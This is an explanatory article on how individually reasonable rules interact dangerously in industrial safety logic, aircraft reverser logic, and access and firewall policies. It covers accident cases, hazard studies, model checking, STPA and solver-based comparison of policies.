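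CSB's *ExxonMobil Torrance Refinery Electrostatic Precipitator Explosion* (2017) found that the company had set no safe operating limits for Safe Park and had not decided which conditions required a full shutdown. It also had no instruments to detect hydrocarbons flowing towards the precipitator, so nothing switched the precipitator off. People made the crucial decisions at Torrance, so it is only partly a case of rules interacting. But the refinery had designated the valve as safety-critical, which was correct in one mode and falsely reassuring in another.

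### Trips that moved the danger elsewhere

A trip usually protects one piece of equipment, and its designers may not consider what it does to the next. In August 1997, a French ammonia plant had a scrubber, a vessel that separated out gases that wouldn't condense. An electrical fault sent a false signal that a compressor had stopped, and this triggered the following sequence:

1. The control system closed the valve that drained liquid ammonia from the scrubber.
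2. Liquid continued to enter the scrubber and filled it completely.
3. A separate local controller, which was supposed to release the unwanted gases, released liquid ammonia instead.

The leak made several workers ill. Closing the drain would probably have been reasonable if the compressor had really stopped, because little new liquid would have arrived. The local controller's job was also reasonable as long as the top of the vessel held only gas. The plant later replaced the local level control with a central system that had an alarm, and made the response to a stopped compressor independent of the ordinary controls.

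Unnecessary shutdowns can cause pollution even when every protective system works. At a French petrochemical site in 2002, someone testing an idle boiler mistakenly closed the fuel valve of the working boiler. The loss of steam shut down a steam cracker, which splits hydrocarbons into smaller molecules, and the site burned off 800 tonnes of hydrocarbons in its flare. In a smaller accident at a French glue factory in 2004, automatic valves closed so quickly that the sudden pressure damaged the pipework. Caustic soda leaked out, and some of it reached a river.

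Designers also face a difficult choice about whether a safety shutdown should release by itself. In April 2006, a faulty sensor at a French chemical plant reported high pressure in the heater of a distillation column. The control system shut off both the sulphur dichloride feed and the steam that heated it, which was the right response to that reading. Technicians then disconnected the sensor for maintenance. The steam valve opened, presumably because the controller treated the missing signal as low pressure, and the heater went from 24 to 120 degrees in half an hour. Sulphur dichloride escaped and produced hydrogen chloride gas in the building. The plant then added a separate safety circuit that prevents an automatic restart after high pressure. In HSE's terms, this makes the new circuit a trip, whereas the original response behaved like an interlock because it could release by itself.

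A trip that has to be reset by hand creates a danger if nobody resets it. On 3 June 2014, Shell was restarting a plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands after replacing a catalyst. When the liquid level in a separator got high, a trip closed the separator's gas vent to keep liquid out of the flare. IChemE lists the operator's failure to reset it among the critical factors in the accident. The basic cause was an unexpected reaction between the new catalyst and ethylbenzene, the liquid used to warm the reactors. With the vent closed, gas couldn't leave by its normal route as the pressure rose. Two explosions followed, which injured two people and threw debris 800 metres, according to Aerossurance's *Moerdijk Explosion*.

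A rule for recognising faulty sensors can also hide a real emergency. When dimethyl ether leaked from a hose at a French cosmetics factory in 2012, the gas concentration exceeded the detectors' range. The system classified the off-scale readings as sensor malfunctions and took no action. An operator happened to notice the leak. The manufacturer had found this defect in its electronic cards in 2008 and corrected it, but the factory still had the old cards. A gas detector is most likely to go off scale in the worst leaks, although treating impossible readings as faults is sensible for most instruments.

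The French Ministry of Ecology writes that it is "quite commonplace" for automatic shutdown sequences to turn minor incidents into serious accidents. It gives no figure, and the example it cites, a methanol fire at a flare in 2006, doesn't fit very well because a very high liquid level failed to trigger the required safety response. The polystyrene and ammonia accidents support the ministry's point better, but they don't show how often such accidents happen.

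### Counting where the mistakes began

HSE looked for the stage at which such mistakes enter a system. *Out of control* (HSE, 2003) uses the same incidents as its 1995 first edition, describing 12 in detail and summarising another 22. The percentages below come from FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*, and the numbers of incidents follow from them.

| Stage of the primary cause | Share | Incidents, out of 34 |
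|---|---|---|
| Specification | 44% | 15 |
| Changes after commissioning | 20% | 7 |
| Design and implementation | 15% | 5 |
| Operation and maintenance | 15% | 5 |
| Installation and commissioning | 6% | 2 |

A specification states what the system should do. The rule "On any fault, hold all the controls" is a specification error, because the reactor will overheat even if a programmer implements the rule perfectly. In HSE's sample, 65% of the primary causes were present before normal operation began.

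These percentages are very uncertain. Even if HSE had drawn the 34 incidents at random, the true share for specification could plausibly be anywhere from about 29% to 61%, and only two incidents separate changes after commissioning from design. In fact, HSE chose case studies to show that obvious defects could have been prevented, which probably favoured incidents whose cause was easy to identify afterwards. Assigning each incident a single primary cause also requires judgement. An engineer could blame the accident in the ICI newsletter on the specification, the faulty oil sensor, or the study that missed the problem.

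The French review is larger. It covers 325 accidents up to 2012 in which the information-processing part of an automated system, including its operators, played a role. It attributes 45% of the root causes to specification and design, and 46% to operation, including training and maintenance. HSE's nearest equivalent to the 45% is 59%, its combined share for specification and design. The French figure may be lower because the ministry included many accidents in which operators missed or misread information. The ministry also warns that some industries report accidents more fully than others.

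Both studies suggest that many dangerous errors are present before a plant starts up, though neither counts how many came from rules that looked reasonable individually. Over half of the French accidents happened outside normal operation, such as during maintenance or restarts. That share is large if most plants run normally most of the time, as seems likely, and it fits the idea that designers write fault responses with normal operation in mind.

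### Hazard studies of control logic

Engineers usually look for these problems with a hazard and operability study, or HAZOP. The traditional version examines a drawing of the pipes and equipment. Margetts, writing in 1987, adapted it to control logic:

1. A process engineer, an instrument engineer, the plant manager and the engineer who specified the logic meet and take one step of the program at a time.
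2. They combine each of four properties (flow, level, temperature and pressure) with guide words such as "no", "less", "more", "reverse", "early" and "late".
3. For each combination that makes sense, they discuss how it could happen, what the program would do, and what the consequences would be.
4. They also ask what would happen if each measurement read zero, read full scale, was wrong or drifted.
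5. They decide whether to change the logic or add protection, such as an alarm or a separate trip.

Margetts applied this to a reactor whose program repeatedly checked three instruments and four valves. Applying the guide words to temperature brought up a variable that the program didn't use, which was how fast the temperature was rising. A runaway reaction can heat up quickly while still below the temperature limit, so the study called for an additional alarm and trip based on the rate of rise. The reactor's existing temperature transmitter could supply the data.

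In some of the French accidents, the question about a zero reading could have revealed that disconnecting the pressure sensor would turn on the steam, and the one about a full-scale reading could have revealed how the gas detectors would respond to a large leak. Margetts published these questions almost 20 years before the first of the accidents. For the batch reactor, considering "less flow" or "late flow" at the step after adding catalyst would have shown the team the danger of insufficient cooling.

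But they would have traced that danger to a low-oil signal only if they had known about Rule 3. The company had carried out a study of this type, but according to the IChemE newsletter, the team treated the computer as a "black box" and didn't understand how it worked. They should have asked exactly what the computer would do for every deviation, including the loss of an input or output signal, and what would then happen in the plant.

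The same newsletter describes a power failure after which a computer printed a long list of alarms. The designers had expected the operator to shut the plant down immediately, but he watched the list print and wondered what to do.

Examining more situations helps. After Torrance, the CSB asked the company to assess each safety-critical device in every mode, including start-up, shutdown and Safe Park, as recorded in *Status Change Summary ExxonMobil (EM Torrance R3) CAA*. Software can also prompt engineers to consider interactions. *Concurrent Safe State Hazards*, part of a GE Vernova software manual, instructs them to record what could go wrong when several functions enter their safe states at the same time. But 20 fault signals make 190 pairs, and considering each pair in eight phases gives 1,520 cases, too many to discuss properly in a meeting. Model checking can search far more cases,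 but it also depends on someone describing how the plant behaves.

At Moerdijk, that description was wrong. Tests in 1977 had found that the original catalyst didn't react with ethylbenzene, but more of the active metals in the replacement were oxidised. A team asking about "more pressure" during the restart could have considered the closed vent and still concluded from those tests that the reactor had no source of extra gas.

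## Model checking of safety logic

Model checking automatically searches all the reachable states of a model for a violation of a stated property. Engineers must supply both the model and the property.

### From program to state model

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, built a tool called PLCverif because few control engineers can write such models by hand. *PLCverif* (2022), a paper on the tool's status, names two obstacles that kept PLC engineers from using model checking: the models require a deep understanding of the checking tools, and many real programs have too many states. PLCverif deals with both roughly as follows:

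1. It translates the PLC program into an automaton, a diagram of points in the program with arrows between them. Each condition in the program becomes a condition on an arrow, and each assignment becomes a change of value along one.
2. It repeats the program scan after scan. At the start of each scan, any input that the engineer hasn't restricted can take any value.
3. It simplifies the model to reduce the number of states.
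4. It passes the model and the property to a model checker, which searches for a violation.

According to *ESBMC-PLC+*, the default checker, CBMC, uses a solver to find out whether any inputs could cause a violation within a fixed number of scans, k. If it finds none, a violation could still occur in scan k + 1. For example, if a timer runs for five seconds and each scan takes 100 milliseconds, a search of 40 scans would end before the timer expired. To cover the timer's expiry, k has to be at least 51. Another checker, nuXmv, can prove that a property holds for any number of scans.

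Suppliers of nuclear control systems often don't release their source code. Analysts at VTT, Finland's state-owned research centre, therefore work from function block diagrams, in which lines connect boxes such as "AND", "delay" and "memory". They write a small model of each type of block from its user manual, then connect copies of these models as the diagram shows. Each signal in the model carries a value and a fault bit, which records whether the control system treats the value as valid.

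### Requirements as temporal logic

Temporal logic adds operators to ordinary logic for describing how a system behaves over time. Four of them are enough for the examples here.

| Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|
| G p | p is true in every state |
| X p | p is true in the next state |
| F p | p is true now or in some later state |
| O p | p is true now or was true in some earlier state |

In the archive example, the requirement that the gas valve is never open while a person is inside is written as G ¬(valve open ∧ person inside). A counterexample to this formula is a path that ends in a state where the valve is open and a person is inside. The formula F p requires p to become true eventually, so a counterexample to it is a path where p is never true and which ends in a loop the system can repeat forever.

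The requirement "high pressure opens the relief valve" becomes the formula G(high pressure → open). Pakonen, Buzhinsky and Björkman (2021) point out in *Model checking reveals design issues leading to spurious actuation* that a formula of this kind also holds if the valve opens unnecessarily, which engineers call spurious actuation. The reverse formula, G(open → high pressure), excludes this. Requirement documents usually omit this prohibition because it seems too obvious to write down.

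If the valve may stay open for a while after the pressure drops, the analyst can write G(open → O high pressure) instead. This requirement is much weaker, because a single moment of high pressure satisfies it from then on.

### A reverser with a trusted switch

A drastically simplified version of the Learjet 60's reverser logic has three rules:

- Rule 1: IF the squat switch signals "ground" AND the pilots have selected reverse, THEN open the reverser doors; otherwise close them.
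- Rule 2: IF the pilots have selected forward power, THEN give forward thrust above idle.
- Rule 3: IF the switch signals "air" AND the doors are closed, THEN set forward thrust according to the angle of the levers.

The levers can be at idle, forward or full reverse, and full reverse has the same angle as high forward power. The doors take one step to move. In logic, the model is:

next doors = signal ∧ reverse

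thrust = forward ∨ (reverse ∧ ¬signal ∧ ¬doors)

"Doors" is true when the doors are open, "signal" when the switch signals "ground", and "thrust" when forward thrust exceeds idle. The model starts during a take-off run, with the aircraft on the ground, the switch correct, the doors closed and the levers forward. After that, the aircraft can leave or touch the ground at any step, and the pilots can move the levers as they like. The property is that when the aircraft is on the ground and reverse is selected, forward thrust never exceeds idle:

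G((ground ∧ reverse) → ¬thrust)

If the analyst assumes that the switch is always right and adds the line "signal = ground", the model has 12 reachable states, and the property holds in all of them. With reverse selected, thrust can exceed idle only if the switch signals "air", which in this model happens only when the aircraft is in the air.

If the analyst deletes that line and lets the switch give either signal at any time, there are 24 reachable states. Exactly one violates the property: the aircraft is on the ground with reverse selected, the switch signals "air", and the doors are closed. The shortest path to it takes one step, in which the switch fails just as the pilots select reverse, so the doors never open. To find a path more like the Columbia accident, the analyst can restrict the property to cases in which the doors have already opened:

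G((ground ∧ reverse ∧ O doors) → ¬thrust)

The shortest counterexample now has four states.

| State | Aircraft | Switch signals | Levers | Doors | Forward thrust above idle? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | on the ground | ground | forward | closed | yes, for take-off |
| 1 | on the ground | ground | reverse | closed | no |
| 2 | on the ground | air | reverse | open | no |
| 3 | on the ground | air | reverse | closed | yes, violating the property |

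The two models have the same rules and differ only in their assumption about the switch. The proof for the 12-state model is correct, but it doesn't apply to an aircraft with a damaged switch, and an engineer who read only "property holds" couldn't know that.

Changing the rules can remove the need for the assumption. If Rule 3 also required the levers not to be in reverse, the property would hold in all 24 states, regardless of the switch's signal. The pilots would still have the forward levers, so they would lose nothing they need in flight.

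### How much to assume

Pakonen and colleagues model failed hardware by replacing a signal's value and its fault bit with arbitrary values, so the system may or may not detect the failure. This allows some very strange failures, such as a switch that changes its signal on every scan, but they suggest that for safety it may be better to model too many failures than too few.

Too few assumptions are also a problem, because the checker then reports violations that can't happen. In an example from Lopez-Miguel and colleagues, program module 1 always sets a variable to false, and module 2 outputs the opposite of that variable. The requirement is that module 2's output is always true. An analyst who checks module 2 alone gets a counterexample in which the variable is true, although module 1 never produces that value. The analyst can fix this by adding the assumption that the variable is false to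 module 2's requirement, then proving separately that module 1 satisfies it.

Engineers cannot prove that the squat switch will always read correctly, because faulty wiring, a tyre failure or a collision with a deer can make it wrong. They can only judge how likely it is to fail and check what happens if it does.

Analysts also have to choose how much of the plant to model. If the model includes how the reactor responds to its controls, the checker can exclude many impossible situations, but a mistake in that part of the model could also exclude a dangerous situation. Pakonen and colleagues therefore usually model only the control logic and let the plant's measurements vary freely.

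### Incomplete requirements at CERN and GSI

CERN applied PLCverif to the system that protects personnel around its SPS accelerator. The system has too many possible configurations to test them all. According to *Applying Model Checking to Highly-Configurable Safety Critical Software* (2022), the work improved the original specification and led engineers to correct bugs in the program before the system went into service. ESBMC-PLC+ reports that some of the safety violations had already passed a manual review.

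CERN then formally verified the PLC program for the Personnel Access System at GSI, a laboratory in Germany. The system keeps people out of areas exposed to particle beams. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues believe this was the first time one organisation had trusted another to formally verify a complete safety-critical PLC project. GSI's engineers wrote the requirements, one CERN team wrote the program, and another CERN team verified it.

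The paper doesn't report how many discrepancies the verifiers found, but it identifies incomplete requirements as the most common kind across CERN's projects. The program did what the engineers wanted, but their written requirements did not fully describe that behavior. For example, one requirement might turn an output on when signal A is present, and another might turn it off when signal B is present. If both signals are present, the later statement in the program determines the output because it overwrites the earlier one, whereas ONCOCIN stopped at the first rule that succeeded.

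Lopez-Miguel and colleagues suggest three solutions: giving one requirement priority, adding conditions so that only one can apply, or stating that A and B can't occur together. The last is the riskiest, because a stuck sensor could make that statement false.

The GSI program also used functions whose code Siemens keeps secret. The verifiers ran these functions in a simulator, wrote their own versions, and checked that the results matched. Their version of one function, which raises an error if a device doesn't respond in time, took about 100 lines. They compared it with the original in six scenarios of 25 scans each. The proof for the whole program therefore also depends on the original matching their version in situations they did not simulate.

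### Hidden faults in Finnish nuclear plants

The most detailed results come from VTT, which has checked control logic for Finnish nuclear plants since 2008. *Model-checking I&C logics* (Pakonen, 2021) reports 66 confirmed design issues by 2020 ("I&C" stands for instrumentation and control). Pakonen's doctoral thesis, *Practical solutions for the model-checking of fault-tolerant instrumentation and control system logics* (2025), puts the total at over a hundred, including some in railway systems. The 2021 paper gives this breakdown, in which one issue can belong to several categories.

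| Characteristic | Issues, out of 66 |
|---|---|
| Could cause spurious actuation | 22 (33%) |
| Depended on events coinciding within milliseconds | 20 (30%) |
| Involved improper or badly timed operator actions | 18 (27%) |
| Arose from several control systems interacting | 8 (12%) |
| Left an output permanently frozen | 5 (8%) |

Most of the designs had already gone through conventional checks and tests, so the results are good evidence that model checking finds faults those methods miss. They don't measure how many faults model checking itself misses, since nobody planted faults or compared the methods on equal terms. Spurious actuation is probably over-represented among the faults found, because ordinary testing is better at finding a missing response than an unwanted one.

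One of these faults is a particularly clear unintended harmful inference. The logic controlled a safety device, and the relevant part amounted to three rules:

- Rule 1: IF too few measurements are valid, THEN output zero.
- Rule 2: IF someone switches on the control mode, THEN keep the latest stored measurement as the target.
- Rule 3: IF the measurement is above the target, THEN move the device towards closed.

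Just after a restart, no valid measurements have arrived, so Rule 1 outputs zero as a placeholder, which is harmless on its own. In the next scan, valid measurements arrive at the same moment someone switches on the control mode. Rule 2 keeps the zero from the previous scan, which is then used as if it were a measurement. The real measurement is almost certainly higher, so Rule 3 closes the device when it shouldn't.

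The full design had 73 blocks. A tester would have needed to restart the system and then make two unrelated events coincide. If each event happens once at a random time in an hour-long test, and a scan takes 100 milliseconds, the chance that they fall in the same scan is about 1 in 36,000. The model checker covers every order of events that the model allows, so it doesn't rely on the two events coinciding by chance.

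Pakonen's *Examples of I&C design issues found with model checking* describes another fault. The logic was supposed to let staff disconnect only one of three backup subsystems at a time. If they turned off the first switch and turned on the second in the same scan, then did the same with the second and third, the logic only ever detected one active switch, and all three subsystems ended up disconnected. In a third design, an operator who pressed "acknowledge" before an alarm sounded could stop it from sounding.

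The danger these faults posed is less clear. Pakonen's estimates of their potential effects range from a failed routine test to the loss of a safety function. But Pakonen and colleagues warn that some may be purely theoretical, since systems outside the models might have prevented any harm. The operator of the Loviisa plant did change the design of two systems as a result of the findings, including the one that shuts down the reactor. Finland's nuclear regulator considers model checking very effective for finding defects that may be practically impossible to detect with a test rig or plant simulator.

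### Limits of scale

The number of states does not reliably predict how long a check will take. Pakonen and colleagues checked one model with about 3 × 10⁵⁹ reachable states in less than two seconds, while another with about 2 × 10²⁰ took over a minute. The checker, NuSMV, represents large sets of states as logical formulas instead of listing them, and these formulas are much more compact for some systems than for others.

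NuSMV handles only whole numbers and simple arithmetic, so analysts often reduce a temperature to two values, one below the limit and one above it. This works if the logic only compares the temperature with that limit. Values that the logic stores and reuses need more detail, which can make the check much slower.

For the most complicated functions, VTT often had to model only one of a system's four redundant divisions, or part of one. This is a serious restriction because 8 of the 66 faults appeared only when several systems interacted. The 2025 thesis describes two ways to address it. One uses a checker that handles real numbers, and the other proves properties of the parts separately and then combines the results. These techniques have already revealed faults in logic that people had thought too complex to check.

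Model checking can miss errors even when the models are larger. Pakonen and colleagues note that an analyst can make one mistake in the model and another in the property. The incorrect property may then hold for the incorrect model, which hides both mistakes. Their models are also based on the block diagrams, so they can't reveal an error in the code that runs on the controller.

### Finding the properties

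System-Theoretic Process Analysis, or STPA, is a method for working out what a system must never do. Leveson, who developed it at MIT, describes four steps:

1. Identify the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them.
2. Draw the control structure, which shows who or what controls each part of the system, with what commands and what feedback.
3. Find the unsafe control actions, which are commands that could lead to a hazard.
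4. Work out how each unsafe control action could come about.

When STPA is applied to the reverser, the hazard is that the aircraft can't stop on the runway. The engine computer can command "forward thrust above idle", which is unsafe when the aircraft is on the ground with reverse selected. This translates directly into the property in the example. Because STPA starts from the hazard, the property refers to whether the aircraft is actually on the ground. An engineer who started from the program would more naturally refer to the squat switch, since "on the ground" isn't one of the program's inputs.

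Thomas (2013), in *Extending and Automating a Systems-Theoretic Hazard Analysis for Requirements Generation and Analysis*, put the third step into logic. For each command a and context x, the analyst records whether a hazard results:

- HP(a, x) is true if giving the command in that context causes a hazard.
- HNP(a, x) is true if not giving it causes a hazard.
- R(a, x) is true if the controller is required to give it.

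The requirements R must then satisfy two conditions:

HP(a, x) → ¬R(a, x)

HNP(a, x) → R(a, x)

Thomas's main example is a controller for train doors. Opening the doors is hazardous while the train is moving, so the controller must not do it. Keeping them shut is hazardous if the train has stopped and there is an emergency, so the controller must then open them. A program can generate these requirements from a table of such judgements.

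If HP and HNP are both true for the same command and context, no set of requirements can satisfy both conditions, and the program reports a conflict. Thomas describes a conflict of this type over a valve on the main steam line of a nuclear plant. If a tube in the steam generator ruptures, closing the valve helps contain the leak. But if other support systems are also inadequate, keeping the valve open for cooling may be better. Thomas assumes that cooling should take priority, but asks experts to check this.

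The same method can detect conflicts between safety and the system's ordinary purpose. Thomas adds FP(a, x), which is true if the system needs the command to do its job, and requires

HP(a, x) → ¬FP(a, x)

Suppose a railway wants to save time by opening the doors while the train is rolling to a stop at the platform. FP and HP are then both true for "open the doors" in that state. A program can find this conflict, but people have to resolve it, usually by changing the design.

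The way the analyst describes the context can determine whether the analysis finds a conflict. For the Learjet command "stow the reversers", there is no conflict if the context is whether the aircraft is really in the air, because stowing is right in the air and wrong during a rejected take-off. But the controller doesn't have that information. If the context is instead "the squat switch signals air", stowing is hazardous because the aircraft might be on the ground with a damaged switch, but so is not stowing, because it might be flying. This conflict shows that the controller needs either better information or a response that is safe in both cases, such as reducing the engines to idle whenever it stows the reversers with the levers in reverse.

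Evidence for STPA is promising but limited. Thomas reports that it identified safety requirements for spacecraft and air transport that people had not considered during normal development. Leveson acknowledges that very few scientific studies have compared it with HAZOP, and considers a comparison at a fertiliser plant the most useful. An experienced HAZOP team had studied a carbon dioxide removal system there and generated 436 actions, but missed the need to shut off a gas supply valve when another unit tripped. This omission later contributed to a hydrogen fire. A separate team then applied STPA without knowing about the fire. Leveson reports that both methods identified common physical failures, but that the HAZOP left important gaps. The comparison covered only one system, and Leveson isn't a neutral judge.

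STPA also relies on the analysts' beliefs about the plant. In Thomas's method, a program lists the potentially hazardous combinations and engineers delete those they consider harmless, so a mistaken belief like the one about the catalyst at Moerdijk could lead them to delete a combination that is dangerous.

### Cheaper proofs

Cost has long discouraged companies from using formal methods. O'Halloran, Moffat and colleagues (2025), in *Extending the State of the Art for the use of Formal Methods*, write that nuclear developers usually need rare and often expensive skills to apply them. But language models now do much of this work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries, a kind of verification that used to take experts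 years.

The proofs cover 239 entry points to the libraries, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026). Within a model of the processor and operating system, they guarantee that the program exits normally, without crashing or misusing memory, for any input under 64 megabytes. According to a Russian news report, OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), the proofs run to about 180 million lines, and Claude found and prepared fixes for hundreds of bugs in the process. The proofs apply to compiled code, so they also cover a stage of development that VTT's models leave out.

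Anthropic took its properties from existing fuzz tests, which run a program on huge numbers of varied inputs to see whether it crashes. Not crashing is a sensible requirement for almost any program, so nobody had to work out a new requirement for each library. Safety logic has a few general properties like this, such as never sending "open" and "close" commands together and never freezing permanently. If proofs took little effort to produce, checking these properties in all safety logic could become routine.

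They could also make it routine to test assumptions. With 20 sensors, an engineer could repeat a proof 20 times, letting a different sensor give false readings each time, and then 190 more times, once for each pair of sensors. In the reverser model, the first of these runs would find the fatal state.

But the engineer would need the right property for that run. A language model that derived properties from the reverser's existing rules might propose that whenever the switch signals "air", the doors are closed in the next state:

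G(¬signal → X ¬doors)

This holds in all 24 states of the model, so it holds throughout the four-state counterexample, including the step in which the doors close and the engines accelerate the aircraft along the runway.

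## Access and firewall policies whose rules contradict or hide one another

A policy engine usually decides a request in one pass through its rules, so a solver can check every possible request without searching a long sequence of states. But when permit and deny rules conflict, the decision also depends on how the engine combines them.

### Three ways to combine the same rules

In the hospital with conflicting rules about relatives' records, the engine could use any of three common methods:

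- Under first match, it applies the first rule in the list whose conditions hold and ignores the rest.
- Under deny overrides, it refuses a request if any deny rule applies.
- Under permit overrides, it allows a request if any permit rule applies.

Suppose the hospital also has a rule for emergencies, and the engine refuses any request that no rule covers:

- Rule 1: permit doctors to read the records of patients on their ward.
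- Rule 2: deny staff access to their relatives' records.
- Rule 3: permit the resuscitation team to read the record of any patient in cardiac arrest.

| Request | Rules that apply | First match | Deny overrides | Permit overrides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A doctor opens the record of an unrelated patient on the ward | 1 | permit | permit | permit |
| A doctor opens the record of their father, who is on the ward | 1 and 2 | permit | deny | permit |
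| A member of the resuscitation team opens the record of their sister, who is in cardiac arrest on another ward | 2 and 3 | deny | deny | permit |
| A porter opens a neighbour's record | none | deny | deny | deny |

If R₁, R₂ and R₃ are true when the conditions of the corresponding rule hold, the engine allows these requests:

First match: R₁ ∨ (¬R₂ ∧ R₃)

Deny overrides: (R₁ ∨ R₃) ∧ ¬R₂

Permit overrides: R₁ ∨ R₃

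R₂ doesn't appear in the last formula because, under permit overrides with refusal as the default, no deny rule ever changes a decision. Rule 2 was written to protect privacy, but here it has no effect. First match gives the strangest result, because the order of the list alone makes the ban on relatives' records apply to the resuscitation team but not the ward doctor. Moving Rule 2 to the top would give the same results as deny overrides, and moving it to the bottom the same as permit overrides.

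Designers of computer systems usually consider it safer to refuse access, so they tend to favour deny overrides, where a denial takes precedence over a conflicting permission. But in this hospital, that rule could prevent the person trying to restart a patient's heart from seeing her allergies.

In Amazon's policy language Cedar, a deny rule overrides any rule that allows access, but Cedar ignores any rule that causes an error during evaluation (Disselkoen, Eline and colleagues, *How We Built Cedar*, 2024). A deny rule that misspells "owner" as "pwner" may therefore block nothing. Cedar has a separate validator that can catch such mistakes before anyone uses the policy.

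### Firewall rules that hide other rules

A firewall decides which packets of data may pass between networks. Its rules typically specify a packet's source, destination and port number, which identifies the service the packet is for. According to *Misconfiguration Management* (2019), most firewalls apply the first rule that matches a packet, which resolves conflicts between rules but makes new configuration errors possible.

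Al-Shaer, Hamed and colleagues (2005), in *Conflict Classification and Analysis of Distributed Firewall Policies*, classified these errors. *Paper Discussion*, a university commentary on the method, explains that it compares rules two at a time, field by field. For example, "port 80" is a subset of "any port". This invented rule list contains all four anomalies that the method looks for within a single firewall:

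| Order | Source | Destination | Port | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | guest wifi | any server | any | deny |
| 2 | anywhere | web server | 443 | permit |
| 3 | personnel office | web server | 443 | permit |
| 4 | personnel office | payroll server | 443 | permit |
| 5 | anywhere | payroll server | any | deny |
| 6 | auditor's laptop | payroll server | 443 | permit |

- Shadowing occurs when an earlier rule matches every packet that a later rule matches, but takes the opposite action. Rule 5 shadows Rule 6, so the auditor can never reach the payroll server.
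- Generalisation occurs when a later rule matches everything an earlier rule matches and more, with the opposite action. Rule 5 generalises Rule 4. This is often intentional, because it is the normal way to write an exception.
- Correlation occurs when two rules with opposite actions each match some, but not all, of the other's packets. Rules 1 and 2 both match a guest who visits the web server, so their order decides whether the guest gets through.
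- Redundancy means the same as in an expert system. Rule 3 is redundant because Rule 2 already permits its packets.

Shadowing is a form of masking, and it is easier to notice when the masked rule is a permit rule, because the auditor will complain about being unable to connect. But if a broad permit rule masks a rule that blocks a known attacker, the attacker gets in and no legitimate user notices. Similarly, clinicians in Boston were quick to report extra hospital alerts but not missing ones.

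Comparing rules only two at a time can miss a rule that is hidden by several others together. Suppose one rule permits ports 1 to 500, the next permits ports 501 to 1000, and a third denies ports 400 to 600. Each permit rule covers only part of the deny rule's range, but together they cover all of it. A solver can detect this by searching for a packet that matches the deny rule but neither permit rule. No such packet exists, so the deny rule never takes effect.

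### Errors in working firewalls

In 2004, Avishai Wool of Tel Aviv University published a survey of 37 rule sets from real corporate Check Point firewalls. According to OpenNET, the survey looked for 12 misconfigurations that would allow more access than a typical company's security policy permits. Wool cautioned that the sample was not random and was very small, since hundreds of thousands of Check Point firewalls were in use. His *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors* (2010) repeated the survey on a larger scale.

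The larger study added a second manufacturer. It again found that firewalls were poorly configured and that more complex rule sets had more errors, but unlike in 2004, newer software versions did not seem to have fewer errors. flyingpenguin's *Firewall Rule Complexity Studies* gives the sample as 80 Check Point and Cisco firewalls and quotes two of Wool's figures. 42% of the firewalls let Microsoft services in from outside, which left the networks open to many internet worms, and 75% of the most complex firewalls had at least 20 errors.

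Even if the 80 firewalls had been a random sample, the true figure for Microsoft services could plausibly have been from 31% to 53%. Wool had a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded AlgoSec, which sells software for analysing firewall rules.

These figures describe firewalls of more than 15 years ago, and they count excessive access rather than rules that hide one another. A single careless rule can allow excessive access, for example by letting in Microsoft services. Interactions between rules could explain the link between complexity and errors, but longer lists also give administrators more chances to make ordinary mistakes. In either case, Wool's advice to install a separate firewall for each part of the network is sensible, because it keeps each list short.

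### A change of order at Cloudflare

Cloudflare carries traffic for many websites. Like other large networks, it uses a protocol called BGP to tell connected networks which blocks of internet addresses, called prefixes, it can reach. A policy determines which prefixes each router advertises, and the router evaluates the policy's terms in order. If a router stops advertising a prefix, other networks can no longer reach those addresses.

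On 21 June 2022, Cloudflare's engineers deployed a change to the company's route advertisement policies. According to btw.media, they only wanted to standardise some informational labels on routes used within each site. But the change also put a term about disabled prefixes ahead of the terms that should have advertised those routes. In its account of the outage, Cloudflare (2022) explains that this re-ordering made it withdraw a critical subset of its prefixes.

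The outage affected 19 data centres, which made up only about 4% of Cloudflare's network but handled roughly half of all requests. Cloudflare's own servers could no longer communicate normally. According to iTnews' *Cloudflare black-holed its own traffic for an hour*, important routers also became unreachable, which presumably made the mistake harder to undo.

The engineers could have read each term separately and found nothing wrong. This resembles firewall shadowing because one term took effect before others that would have given a different result.

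In another Cloudflare incident, a condition was much broader than its name suggested. A policy accepted every route of type "internal" and advertised it to other networks. Cloudflare's *Route leak incident on January 22, 2026* (2026) explains that on these routers "internal" also covered routes learned through the version of BGP that Cloudflare uses inside its own network. Its routers in Miami therefore advertised internal routes to all their BGP neighbours. Unlike the 2022 mistake, which was visible in the order of the terms, this one could be spotted only by an engineer who knew exactly what "internal" meant on those routers.

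In 2022 the engineers wanted the change to leave the advertised prefixes the same. Software can check a requirement like this by comparing the old policy with the new one, so nobody has to list the prefixes.

### Asking a solver for the difference

An SMT solver can compare two access policies, A and B, as follows:

1. A program translates each policy into a formula that is true for exactly the requests the policy allows.
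2. The solver looks for a request that makes A ∧ ¬B true, which means that A allows it and B refuses it.
3. The solver then looks for a request that makes B ∧ ¬A true.

If neither search finds a request, the policies are equivalent. If only one does, one policy is more permissive. If both do, each policy allows something that the other refuses. Any request the solver finds is a counterexample to equivalence.

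For the hospital under first match and deny overrides, the formula in step 2 is:

(R₁ ∨ (¬R₂ ∧ R₃)) ∧ ¬((R₁ ∨ R₃) ∧ ¬R₂)

This simplifies to R₁ ∧ R₂. The only requests that first-match allows but deny-overrides refuses are those from a doctor whose relative is on the ward. A search for requests that deny-overrides allows but first-match refuses finds none, so deny-overrides is strictly less permissive. A tester who tried thousands of random pairs of doctors and patients might never have picked a related pair.

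Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud computing business, built a tool called Zelkova to do this for its customers' policies. Backes, Bolignano and colleagues, in *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT*, describe how it works, using files for a university course. Policy X permits students to read the exam, and permits teaching assistants to read both the exam and the answers. Policy Y permits everyone to read every file in the course folder, but denies students the answers. AWS uses deny overrides, so the formulas are:

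X = X₀ ∨ X₁

Y = Y₀ ∧ ¬Y₁

X₀ and X₁ represent the two permit statements in X, while Y₀ and Y₁ represent the permit and deny statements in Y. No request satisfies X ∧ ¬Y, so Y allows everything that X allows. But many requests satisfy Y ∧ ¬X, such as a student reading the class roster. Y also lets anyone on the internet read the folder. Its deny statement applies only to requests from students, so a student who asked for the answers without signing in would get them.

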